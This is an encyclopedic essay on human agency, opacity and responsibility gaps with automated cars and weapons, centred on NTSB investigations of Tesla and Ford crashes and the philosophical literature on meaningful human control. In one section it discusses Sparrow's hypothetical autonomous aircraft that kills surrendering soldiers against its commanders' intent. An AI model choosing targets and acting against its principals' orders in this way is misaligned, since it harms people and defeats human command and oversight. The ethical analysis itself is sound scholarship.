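# Human agency and control over technologies their users cannot fully understand or direct

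## What it means not to understand or direct a technology

Many people now rely on automated systems whose workings they cannot inspect and whose behaviour they can only partly steer. Cars that hold their own lane are the most familiar example, and the software in aircraft and weapons raises similar difficulties. This reliance bears on human agency, the capacity to act for one's own reasons and bring about what one intends. It also bears on responsibility, because somebody normally has to account for the harm when a machine goes wrong. Philosophers and engineers who want a standard that designers could build to and inspectors could check use the term *meaningful human control* for human control that keeps people rightly responsible for what an automated system does.

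### The stopped truck

A car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while the person behind the wheel supervises. Its software has not recognised a truck standing in the lane ahead, so the car does not slow down. The driver can still use the brake pedal, but the car gives no warning that they need to.

Almost exactly this happened in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018. A Tesla Model S was following other traffic on a freeway under Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed. A fire truck was stopped across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to describe the last seconds in *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). Three to four seconds before impact, the vehicle in front changed lanes to avoid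 the truck. The Tesla, then doing about 21 mph, no longer detected anything to follow and sped up towards its set speed of 80 mph. (The driver told investigators he had set it to 65.) The first collision warning came 0.49 seconds before the crash, and the car hit the truck at about 31 mph, injuring nobody.

A car with this kind of cruise control also accelerates when the lane really is clear, so a driver who felt the acceleration could not have told from it that anything was wrong. Engineers call it a *silent failure* when automation fails without warning the person supervising it. The driver was not supervising the car well. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, a witness thought he was looking down at a device in his hand, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision or made it less severe. The NTSB also listed Autopilot's design among the probable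 causes, because the design let him disengage from driving.

Newer cars have had the same problem. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked. One driver was distracted and the other impaired, but the agency also judged that the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not have handled the situation.

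### Two deficits

A driver in this position may lack an understanding of the system, or the ability to direct it, or both.

The first lack is *opacity*, which means that users cannot tell how a system arrives at what it does. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, examined spam filters, credit scoring and similar classifiers, and identified three sources of opacity: companies and states keep their methods secret, most people have no technical training, and machine learning works at a scale and complexity that can defeat even a trained reader with full access. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, find all three in cars. Distinguishing the sources matters because their remedies differ. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and training users addresses their lack of expertise, but neither helps much when a network's own developers cannot retrace a particular decision.

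The Culver City crash fits this scheme imperfectly. Tesla's owner's manual warned that the cruise control may not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph and when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. The warning took no engineering knowledge to understand, but the driver, who owned the manual, had not read it. Even a careful reader would not have known whether the car had registered this particular truck, at a speed well below 50 mph. Tesla told investigators that automatic braking requires the radar and the camera to agree, and that unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent the classification. A driver cannot check this from the seat. A supervisor needs to know the system's present state quickly, and knowing its general limits is not enough for that. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time they have, since an engineer with the logs might work out in a week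 what the driver needed to know in three seconds.

People may be unable to direct a system because they lack the authority, time, controls or skill. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard vocabulary, allows a highly automated car in a tight curve to delay handing over control when its user asks for it. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, mentions missile defences that have to react faster than any human could decide. Some vehicles have no driving controls, so passengers can at most trigger an emergency stop. Even in a vehicle with a steering wheel, someone who never learned to drive can do little to direct it.

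A user can lack understanding of a technology, control over it, or both. The driver of an ordinary car has both, at least for practical purposes, since she knows what the brake does and can press it. Passengers on an airport people mover understand it well enough, because it follows a fixed course, but cannot direct it. Owners of partly automated cars often have control without understanding. They can brake whenever they like, but the 16 drivers whom Perry and Ammari interviewed had to guess at what their cars could detect. One had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another believed that his car avoided only things that look like a cone. Both drove Teslas with the beta version of Full Self-Driving software. Swerving around a deer is inconsistent with avoiding only cone-like objects, so at least one of these accounts was wrong unless their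 software versions differed. Coeckelbergh's example of a user who lacks both understanding and control is the pilot of a Boeing 737 MAX who does not know why the automation keeps pushing the nose down and cannot stop it in time.

The driver in Culver City went through two of these positions in about four seconds. His brake and steering wheel worked throughout, so until the last half-second he could direct the car without understanding what it was doing. Once the warning sounded, he had the information but no time to use it. He needed to watch the road rather than understand the software, but he may not have understood how much the system depended on his watching.

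### Control, knowledge and responsibility

*Causal control* is the power to change what a system does by acting on it, for instance by braking. It is neither enough for responsibility nor always necessary. A toddler who grabs the steering wheel has causal control of the car, but nobody blames them. The Autopilot version in the Culver City car let drivers in slow traffic keep their hands off the wheel for ten minutes before it alerted them. Whoever approved that interval was nowhere near the freeway, but it still makes sense to ask whether they are responsible. Philosophers therefore look for a more demanding kind of control, such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *guidance control*, which requires that the action come from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the agent's own.

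SAE International avoided the word "control", except for the mechanical control of a vehicle's motion, because lawyers, engineers and the public mean different things by it. Saying that a driver "does not have control" can also wrongly suggest that she has lost all authority over the car.

The classical account of responsibility goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. In Coeckelbergh's summary, people are responsible for an action if they are its source and have enough control over it, and if they know what they are doing. Users who cannot direct a technology may not meet the control condition, and those who cannot understand it may not meet the knowledge condition. Aristotle's list of things an agent may be ignorant of includes the instrument he is using. Coeckelbergh observes that philosophers often overlook this item, and he argues that someone who uses a self-driving car every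 day without knowing how it makes decisions does not, in a sense, know what he is doing.

Few drivers could explain their anti-lock brakes, yet nobody thinks them irresponsible for using them, so this argument is too strong if taken without qualification. Coeckelbergh concedes something similar when he writes that one should probably not demand fuller explanations from users of AI than from anyone else. How much a person needs to know depends on their role. In the case of the stopped truck, the driver needs to know only that the car may fail to brake for a stationary vehicle, possibly without warning.

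A person who fails one of the conditions may still be responsible. People can be to blame for their own ignorance, as with the unread manual, or for handing over a power they should have kept. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always someone to hold responsible in such cases, or whether some harms fall into a *responsibility gap*, where someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions.

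The word "responsible" itself covers several relations:

- *Culpability* is deserving blame for what happened. It depends most directly on the control and knowledge conditions.
- *Answerability* is the duty and ability to explain one's decisions to those they affect. A judge who cannot say why a program recommended a longer sentence falls short here, even if the sentence happens to be fair.
- *Legal liability* is what the law can make a person or company pay or suffer. It sometimes attaches to people who did nothing blameworthy.
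- *Forward-looking responsibility* is the duty to make things go well from now on. After an earlier Tesla crash, for example, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged.

In practice, a finding about what caused a crash is not a finding of culpability or liability. The NTSB named Autopilot's design, the driver's inattention and overreliance, and his disregard of the manufacturer's warnings as the probable cause of the Culver City crash, but stated in the same document that it does not assign fault or blame. US law also keeps NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages.

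### Who must watch and who must act

Debates about automated cars rely heavily on the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an association of engineers, first published in 2014. The levels divide the moment-to-moment work of driving between the driver and the system. This work includes steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events, but not choosing the destination. The levels also specify who performs the *fallback*, the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

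| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who must watch the road | Who must act when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one of the two, driver the other | Driver, continuously | Driver, at once |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver, continuously | Driver, at once, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | User, after a request to intervene or an evident vehicle fault |
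| 4, high automation | System, within set conditions | System | System, for example by pulling over |
| 5, full automation | System, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | System | System |

The distinction between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for the stopped truck. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the SAE chart, explains that people using a feature at Level 2 or below are driving even with their feet off the pedals and their hands off the wheel, while people using one at Level 3 or above are not driving even if they are in the driver's seat. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a simpler test, which is that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may have a Level 2 feature for the motorway and a Level 4 feature for parking.

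The definition of Level 2 driving automation allows for failures without warning. SAE International notes that a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, which is why the driver must supervise it. A Level 2 car that fails to recognise a stopped truck may therefore be working as its level permits. At Level 3, the user may stop watching but must stay ready to respond, and the system must hand over control immediately when the user asks. At Level 4, the user may sleep, and the system may delay the handover.

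A level describes this division of tasks but does not settle who is responsible for a crash. SAE International states that the roles are technical, not legal. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they intend the feature to do, and no test can conclusively verify it. SAE still calls a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep the "fallback-ready user". The level specifies the user's intended role, not whether a person could perform it or whether the manufacturer was right to expect it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) states that drivers of Level 2 cars remain legally responsible while being less active in control, but the legal part of that claim has to come from traffic law. It is easy to confuse the technical roles with legal responsibility, since one of SAE's stated purposes is to help lawmakers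 settle the scope of their rules.

Researchers need different kinds of evidence to judge whether people can do what a level of driving automation requires of them, which is a factual question, and whether it is fair to hold them to it, which is partly a moral one. Philosophers work out what responsibility requires, and legal texts show whom a state will hold to account. Simulators let researchers stage silent failures safely, though George and colleagues, who tested 24 people aged 23 to 36 from around one university, call their results preliminary. Interviews and judgement studies record what people believe and whom they blame. Crash investigations and fleet records show what vehicles did on real roads, but they have gaps. On the Culver City trip, for example, Autopilot ran for 29 minutes and detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds of that time, but the sensor measured torque on the steering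 wheel, which does not show whether the driver was looking at the road.

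## Arguments about whether responsibility is lost

### Matthias on machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the responsibility gap its name. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about elevators, a Mars rover and Sony's robot dog rather than cars, but later writers on automated cars and weapons keep returning to his argument. It has four steps:

1. A person is rightly responsible for something only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
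2. To control a machine, a person must be able to predict what it will do, or else to supervise it and step in.
3. Machines that learn while they operate take both abilities away from their makers and their operators.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

The second step relies on Matthias's view of operating manuals. He thinks that a manual, by listing what a machine will do in normal use, transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a properly working candle is solely responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode in normal use.

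The third step concerns how programmers and operators lose control. A programmer writes every statement in an ordinary program and can inspect and correct each one. Training a neural network instead produces a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so the trainer has to test the network to find out what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error, so it makes errors as part of learning. This learning may continue after the machine is in use, and earlier tests then go out of date. Operators lose control for different reasons. A machine may have better information than the person watching it, or it may handle too many variables too quickly, like a computer that coordinates 16 elevators in a 90-floor building. Suppose one of these elevators strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer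 can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since it left the factory.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, where "predict" is ambiguous. Engineers may know roughly how often an adaptive elevator will strand someone without being able to predict which passenger it will strand. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote because, he says, a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. A drunk driver cannot predict which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all, and nobody accepts this as an excuse. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without properly advertising their dangers. If so, his argument shows that nobody controls the particular error but leaves open whether someone is responsible for exposing people to errors of that kind.

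Matthias also needs to explain why these cases are worse than ordinary bad luck. He describes a technician who is steering a Mars rover remotely, in a sandstorm and with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it down a hole. Nobody is responsible for that, he says, and society bears the loss. It is not obvious why losing a learning rover in the same way should be more troubling. His answer is mostly that harms for which nobody is responsible will become common, because society depends more and more on learning machines and will not give them up.

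The unread Tesla manual in the Culver City case is awkward for this theory. The manual described the weakness that led to the crash, so under the theory it should have passed control to the driver. But it said only that the car *may* not brake, so drivers could not predict when the failure would happen and could allow for it only by watching the road all the time. Whether they had control in Matthias's sense therefore depends on whether they could supervise the car.

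### Sparrow's argument by elimination

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it malfunctioned or misread its orders. Sparrow asks who should stand trial. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, since an army that ignores this treats its enemies like vermin. He then examines three candidates.

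On this argument, the programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, because the buyers then accepted the risk. The machine also learns and chooses for itself, so blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a harder case. Sparrow accepts that the officer is responsible if the weapon is merely unpredictable, as he would be for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this no longer holds once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions but don't determine them.

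The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that something can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. Depriving a robot of online chess would not count. The robot would have to suffer in a way that would make people feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition.

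Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to be responsible for what they do. An army could still punish the commanding officer, but it would be for something he could not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer.

Sparrow assumes, before the elimination begins, that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. This assumption excludes the programmers and the officer almost automatically. The argument depends much less on unpredictability than Matthias's does, as the artillery comparison shows. But the assumption is doubtful as a general principle. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, however autonomous the killer is. Sparrow could answer that the killer is responsible too, whereas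 when a child or a robot kills, nobody bears part of the responsibility. But it seems at least as natural to say that an officer who arms children has to answer for what they do because the children cannot. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and looks to the military chain of command for the solution. Responsibility need not fall entirely on one officer if the people who bought the weapon and wrote the rules for its use share it.

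Very little of this applies to cars. Sparrow's opening requirement comes from the ethics of war, and road traffic has no equivalent. Countries permit driving although they know that some people will die in accidents that are nobody's fault. A car that hits a truck it failed to recognise has no reasons for doing so, which makes it more like the stray shell than the vengeful robot. Sparrow's argument would therefore treat the driver like the artillery officer, who is responsible because he knowingly accepted a risk. But the officer is trained in how far shells stray, and most drivers have no comparable training in how their cars fail.

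### Four gaps and one truck

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that both arguments are only about culpability, one of the four gaps they distinguish. They also argue that the problem is older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies have long divided decisions among so many people that no single person is to blame for the result, which philosophers call the *problem of many hands*. Automated driving involves still more parties. One company builds the car, another supplies its digital systems and perhaps a third the machine learning. Other drivers' trips provide data, and public agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

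A *culpability gap* opens when everyone who contributed to a harm has a legitimate excuse. The crash into the stopped truck in Culver City hardly fits this description. The driver was not watching, and Tesla could not claim ignorance of the problem, since its own manual described it. A gap would open if a driver had been watching but could not have reacted in time, and no engineer could reasonably have foreseen that kind of failure. Better information would help in that case if it came early enough. A warning several seconds before the crash would give the driver a real chance to brake and remove her excuse if she did not, while an explanation of the software published a year later would do neither.

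The *moral accountability gap* concerns ordinary why-questions, which people ask one another without necessarily looking for someone to blame. If the fire crew had asked the driver why he did not stop, he could have told them about his coffee and bagel, but not why the car sped up. Tesla could explain that at least in part, as its answers to investigators showed. The gap therefore affected the driver and the people he endangered, and information would narrow it considerably. Companies have commercial reasons not to share that information, including fear of industrial espionage.

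Public agencies and officials also have a duty to explain themselves to the public, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call their inability to do so a *public accountability gap*. Their examples are mostly governments that use private software to decide matters such as welfare. In the case of the truck, the duty would fall on the agencies that let such cars onto the road. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt Mark Bovens's definition of public accountability, which requires a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and an actor who may face consequences. The NTSB asked questions and published its answers, but it does not assign fault, so its disclosure alone leaves open whether anyone may face consequences.

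The *active responsibility gap* opens when people do not know that they have a duty to prevent future harm, or know it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. This was the widest gap in the Culver City case. The driver had ignored his manual, so more information of that kind would probably have made no difference. The car's designers also had a duty to prevent harm. They could have shortened the ten minutes for which the car allowed drivers to keep their hands off the wheel, and explaining the software would not have shortened them.

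Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that explainable software is neither sufficient to close the gaps, because the causes are partly organisational, nor necessary, because someone who knowingly deploys a system that nobody can explain may be responsible for that decision. Their example is a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that its behaviour is not predictable enough. They are less sure about the responsibility of developers, who have less power over such decisions. They propose designing the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions for meaningful human control.

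### Is the machine acting alone?

Google and Tesla took different positions on responsibility after crashes in 2016. In February a Google test car hit a bus in Mountain View, and Google admitted some responsibility. In May a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck, killing the man in the car. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the system had mistaken the white truck for a piece of sky. Tesla promised to improve its sensors but insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible."

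In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that humans are responsible in both cases, though different humans in each. He rejects Sparrow's picture of a machine that acts independently. A car does have a kind of agency, since it pursues goals, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules, all under the authority of someone who can stop it. A small child can do the same, but neither the child nor the car can yet defend its conduct with reasons or change it in response to criticism, as responsible agency requires.

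Nyholm argues that whether such an agent acts alone depends on who started the activity. A child playing with its toys acts on its own, even with a parent watching. If the parent has told the child to rake leaves and supervises the work, the two are collaborating on the parent's project, even though the child does all the raking. Similarly, if an adult directs a child with a gun in a bank robbery, the adult is responsible even though the child does most of the work. Cars do not choose to go to the grocery store, so Nyholm treats them like the child in the raking and robbery cases. On this view, unpredictability does not change who is responsible, so someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for what it does.

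This is a good answer to Matthias, and to Sparrow as far as present machines go. It works less well when a car fails without warning its driver. In Nyholm's version of the Tesla case, the human supervises the driving and "would take over" if needed. A driver heading for a stopped truck does need to take over, but the car gives her no sign of it. If people cannot keep watching well enough to notice, they are not supervising the car. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm discusses, argue that it would be unfair to expect such attention from users because accidents with automated cars will be so rare. They would instead make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, because a user whose car hits someone has taken the same risk as the others and merely had worse luck.

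Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands at least broadly how it works. In the Culver City crash, the answer to some of these questions is the driver, who could stop the car and see the road, and the answer to others is Tesla, which understood the software and could change it. Nyholm does not try to settle how to divide responsibility in such cases, and he accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of machines that they could neither stop nor update. His argument shows only that if humans really initiate, supervise and manage what a machine does, some of them are responsible for it.

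Story (2022), in *Driving with the Machine*, accepts that driver and car form a team, and argues that members of a team can share the blame for things they did not fully control. A Tesla driver is therefore exposed to *moral luck*, meaning that her blameworthiness depends partly on chance. On this view, if two drivers are equally inattentive and only one happens to meet a stopped truck and hit it, that driver is more to blame. Story adds that even a blameless driver should feel a regret that a bystander need not feel, and perhaps apologise or make amends. This may or may not satisfy the victims. John Danaher has described a *retribution gap*, in which people want someone to punish but nobody is an appropriate target, and a driver's voluntary regret would not fill that gap.

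### No gap, or a gap in control

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of entity, including machines. On a view like this, correcting a faulty car or taking it off the road could be a way of holding it to account. An objection drawn from Sparrow is that people who lost relatives in a crash would not think the car had answered for it by receiving a software update, even if the update might prevent another crash.

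The two sides seem to have different ideas of what responsibility is, and no fact about cars will settle which idea is right. *Responsibility gaps and technology* relates the dispute to an older one about *reactive attitudes*, the feelings, such as resentment and gratitude, that people have in response to one another's conduct. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, a car clearly does not qualify. It could more plausibly qualify if the main purpose of holding something responsible is to improve future behaviour.

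Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that some supposed gaps are accidents for which there is no blame to assign, and that in the others philosophers have overlooked indirect blame, which is blame for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he could have stopped drinking earlier. Similarly, a driver half a second from hitting a truck can do nothing useful, but she could have put down her coffee five minutes earlier.

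Veluwenkamp and Hindriks see the problem as a lack of control. A *control gap* exists when an agent's causal control does not match the moral control it ought to have, or at least to imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A car accelerating towards 80 mph exercises a great deal of causal control but has no moral control. Because such a gap exposes people to unacceptable risk, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to close it. That could mean making the machine a moral agent, giving humans meaningful control over it, engineering it for safety, or using social control.

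This shift is useful because it asks what to do before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't resolve the older problem as fully as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest. A person is indirectly to blame only if they knew, or should have known, at the earlier moment what might follow. Matthias's question therefore arises again about that moment, which may be minutes or years before the harm. The blame may also be much smaller than the harm. Looking down at a phone for two seconds is a minor fault, even if it leads to a death. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention in a footnote that responsibility gaps could be defined by degree, as a shortfall between the blame available and the severity of the event, but their main argument largely doesn't address that version.

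Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) had already argued that some blameless harm is acceptable. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report their argument, societies accept that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They should accept failures by machines too, as long as the machines reduce risk overall, keep the risk to each person as small as possible, and fail as seldom as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming its conclusion. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but there is no agreement yet on what it means for a learning system that several companies have shaped. A standard of technical feasibility also lets experts decide how much risk everyone else has to accept.

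More recently, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) has proposed replacing the single concept with two, *epistemic responsibility gaps* and *control misalignments*. Questions of knowledge are worth separating from questions of control. Someone at a supplier may be fully to blame for a faulty sensor even though no investigator can find out who. Better records would solve that problem, but they would not help when the records are already perfect and show that nobody did anything wrong.

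### Gaps worth having, and people who never had full control

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher took a different approach from the earlier *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017). Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, as when a hospital has more patients than beds. Whoever decides has to live with the choice, and people often try to escape this by deceiving themselves or handing the decision to someone else. Danaher argues that a machine could make some of these decisions with less harm, since it does not suffer from making them. People would gain this relief only by accepting that sometimes nobody is responsible for the outcome.

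But the relief goes to the people who would otherwise have had to choose, while the patient without a bed may now have nobody to ask for reasons. Somebody also decided how the machine would rank patients, and that decision may have been just as tragic, though it was made earlier and less visibly. The argument does not apply to the stopped truck, because braking was the right thing to do and did not require weighing one life against another.

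Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, challenge the comparison that Matthias and his successors draw between machines and people who know what they are doing and control it. They cite research in cognitive science suggesting that people often misjudge their own motives and that much of their behaviour escapes deliberate control. If opacity and weak control ruled out responsibility, people would not have been responsible even before computers existed. Vallor and Vierkant therefore favour theories on which holding people responsible is mainly a way of helping them to become better agents.

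Even if all of this is true, an automated car may still make things worse. A driver who does not understand her own motives can usually see a fire truck and stop for it. People never have complete control, but they can still have too little, and how much they have left in a particular car has to be measured. Vallor and Vierkant argue that machines do raise a new problem, which they call a gap in vulnerability. Blame works partly because people who hold each other responsible can hurt and be hurt. A car cannot be distressed by a crash, as its driver may be. The company behind the car can lose money and reputation, but crash victims are vulnerable in a different way.

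### Answering to the people affected

These arguments all concern what must be true of the person who bears responsibility. Coeckelbergh also considers the people to whom that person is responsible, whom he calls *responsibility patients*. They include passengers, their families and anyone else affected by a decision, and they may reasonably ask for an explanation. In Coeckelbergh's view, someone who relies on an opaque system and cannot give one therefore fails these people and also does not meet the knowledge condition.

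Coeckelbergh moderates the demand for explanation. People explain an action by selecting what the listener wants and needs to know, based on what they think the listener believes, rather than by listing all its causes. A human who uses an automated system only has to do the same, so the goal is a system transparent enough to support the human's explanation, rather than one that explains itself. Coeckelbergh suggests asking the people affected what sort of explanation they want, and he doubts whether societies should allow systems so fast that any question about why they acted comes too late.

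Whether a person can answer for a decision they cannot explain depends on what they are asked. The driver who hits a fire truck can say, without knowing anything about radar, that she was not watching, that she knew the car might not brake, and that she was wrong to rely on it. This answers the fire crew, who are asking why she exposed them to the danger. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's manager could likewise answer for releasing an unpredictable car.

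People can be answerable for using a tool without being able to answer for what it contributed to a decision about one person. Suppose a judge lengthens a sentence because a program has predicted that the defendant will reoffend. She can explain why she uses the program, how often its predictions come true and how much weight she gave to this one. But she cannot tell the defendant what it is about him that justifies the extra years. Her explanation is not enough when the decision has to rest on reasons that apply to him.

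Even the driver needs prior knowledge to answer for what she did. If nobody had told her that the car might ignore stationary vehicles, and she could not have found out, she could say only that she had trusted it like everyone else. Coeckelbergh gives designers and educators much of the responsibility for providing users with the means to answer.

### Which premises need evidence

Several of the positions above rely on empirical claims about people. Philosophers can show without experiments that unpredictability by itself excuses nobody, or that Sparrow's conclusion depends on an assumption about autonomy that one can reject, but they cannot settle by argument whether a driver who has watched an uneventful road for an hour will notice a truck that the car has missed. Matthias says that people often cannot supervise such machines, while Nyholm's cases assume that they can. Indirect blame presupposes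 that users understood the risk when they could still have avoided it, or could fairly have been expected to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always escape blame will take less care, but this prediction about behaviour might be false.

The answers would affect who is responsible as well as whether anyone is. If attentive drivers usually catch silent failures, a driver who misses one because she was reading a message is a plausible person to blame. If even attentive drivers usually miss them, it makes more sense to consider blaming whoever gave drivers this task and could have known they would fail. Many results will lie in between. If eight out of ten people brake in time, someone still has to judge whether that rate makes it fair to hold the other two responsible, because the experiment measures only how often people brake in time.

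## Arguments about what opacity does to the user's agency

An automated car that drives someone home for years without an accident raises no question of blame, but it might still change what its passenger is able to do. People exercise agency by setting goals, choosing how to reach them, and revising both when things go badly or they change their minds. Handing the driving to a system they do not understand can affect each of these abilities, sometimes for the better.

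A self-driving car *extends the agency* of a blind man who has never been able to get a driving licence, because it lets him pursue an end he already had, getting to work, even if he knows nothing about its software. But if he then wants to avoid a certain road to protect his privacy, and he cannot change the route or find out why the car uses that road, delegating the driving has *removed his chance to revise* the means. The car might also *shape his ends*. If it suggests places to stop, and he slowly comes to prefer them without noticing the influence, then what he wants depends partly on whoever programmed the suggestions.

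Opacity is not always the cause of the harm. It did the man no harm while the car was taking him where he wanted to go, and a fixed route would restrict him even if he understood the software perfectly, just as a train's route restricts its passengers. But opacity can keep him from seeing that there is something to revise, and it makes an influence on his preferences much harder to notice.

### Autonomy in the car and in transport policy

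In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) argue that not every step towards full automation takes autonomy away from the user. They start from a report on the ethics of automated vehicles that fourteen experts wrote for the European Commission in 2020, and find in it three dimensions of autonomy that make different demands on designers.

*Self-determination of driving decisions* concerns how the car gets to its destination, for instance when it overtakes and how much room it gives a cyclist. Santoni de Sio and Fossa regard driving as a moral activity, because people show care or carelessness for others in how they drive. Designers should therefore leave a decision to the user where there are solid ethical reasons to. For example, a speed control that the driver could not override in an emergency would be a problem. This reasoning favours cars that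 share control with a human. Users of a fully automated car could set their preferences in advance, but Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt this indirect control would be enough.

*Freedom to pursue a good life through mobility* requires almost the opposite. People who cannot drive because of a disability are usually poor candidates for sharing control too, so they benefit only from a car that does not need their help. Other users would get their travel time back and might have more choice about where to live, though people who value driving itself would lose something. The same ethical value supports both partial and full automation. Santoni de Sio and Fossa do not resolve this conflict, but they hope designers will find new forms of cooperation that do not fit SAE's levels.

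The conflict seems less severe than they suggest. SAE's levels do not cover the choice of destination, and a Level 4 car could let a blind passenger change the route, tell it to pull over, or have it always give cyclists more room. None of this requires eyesight or driving skill. The passenger would still have no say in how the car handles a particular cyclist, but would have far more control than someone whose car accepts only an address.

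*Social deliberation* is about people's power to influence transport policy. If owners could choose whom their cars should spare in an unavoidable crash, their combined choices might increase the risk to cyclists or elderly people, who have no say in the settings of other people's cars. Santoni de Sio and Fossa think that a body representing everyone should make such decisions. They also want designers to involve a wide range of people from the start, because companies that build for wealthy, able-bodied drivers are unlikely to deliver the promised freedom to everyone else. They cite the social scientist David Collingridge's example of road planners who asked citizens which route was best but never whether they needed the road. Designers can do little about that omission, because a company may consult people about its cars but is unlikely to ask whether there should be any.

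### What a passenger stops noticing

Users may also become detached from what is happening around them. *Responsibility and the Moral Phenomenology of Using Self-Driving Cars* (Coeckelbergh, 2016) examines driving as the person in the car experiences it. Coeckelbergh argues that a responsible driver must meet the familiar conditions of control and knowledge and must also perceive other people as people to whom she owes something. A driver who mistakes a person lying on a dark, foggy road for a heap of dirt cannot act responsibly towards that person.

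Ordinary cars already make it hard for a driver to notice other people. At 100 miles an hour she can hardly take in who is around her, and she mostly sees cars because other drivers are hidden inside them. In a self-driving car she becomes a passenger. She no longer has to look at the road, and she loses her driving skills or never acquires them. She may know that such cars sometimes hit people, but she does not notice the particular child at the kerb who might be hurt. Coeckelbergh concludes that she cannot exercise responsibility, because a person can respond only to what she perceives. People outside the car may also be unable to tell what it is about to do, and they are unlikely to see it as another person. Coeckelbergh allows that they might treat it as a "quasi-other", much as people already see some cars as cute or aggressive, but the car could not recognize them in return.

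Coeckelbergh reasons from experience and did not measure it. Experiments on the sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an action and its effects, can test part of the account. Disengagement is also not always a failing. A bus passenger can read a newspaper without letting pedestrians down, because the driver is watching out for them. Driverless cars are new in that no person is watching in the passenger's place. But the car may brake for pedestrians more reliably than the passenger would, and it is then hard to say what pedestrians lose if the car doesn't recognise them as people.

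The account is more worrying for partly automated cars, where somebody still has to watch. Coeckelbergh expects their users to lose skill and attention even for the stretches they drive themselves. Santoni de Sio and Fossa favour shared control for the sake of self-determination, but if Coeckelbergh is right, it could leave people with decisions they are less and less fit to make.

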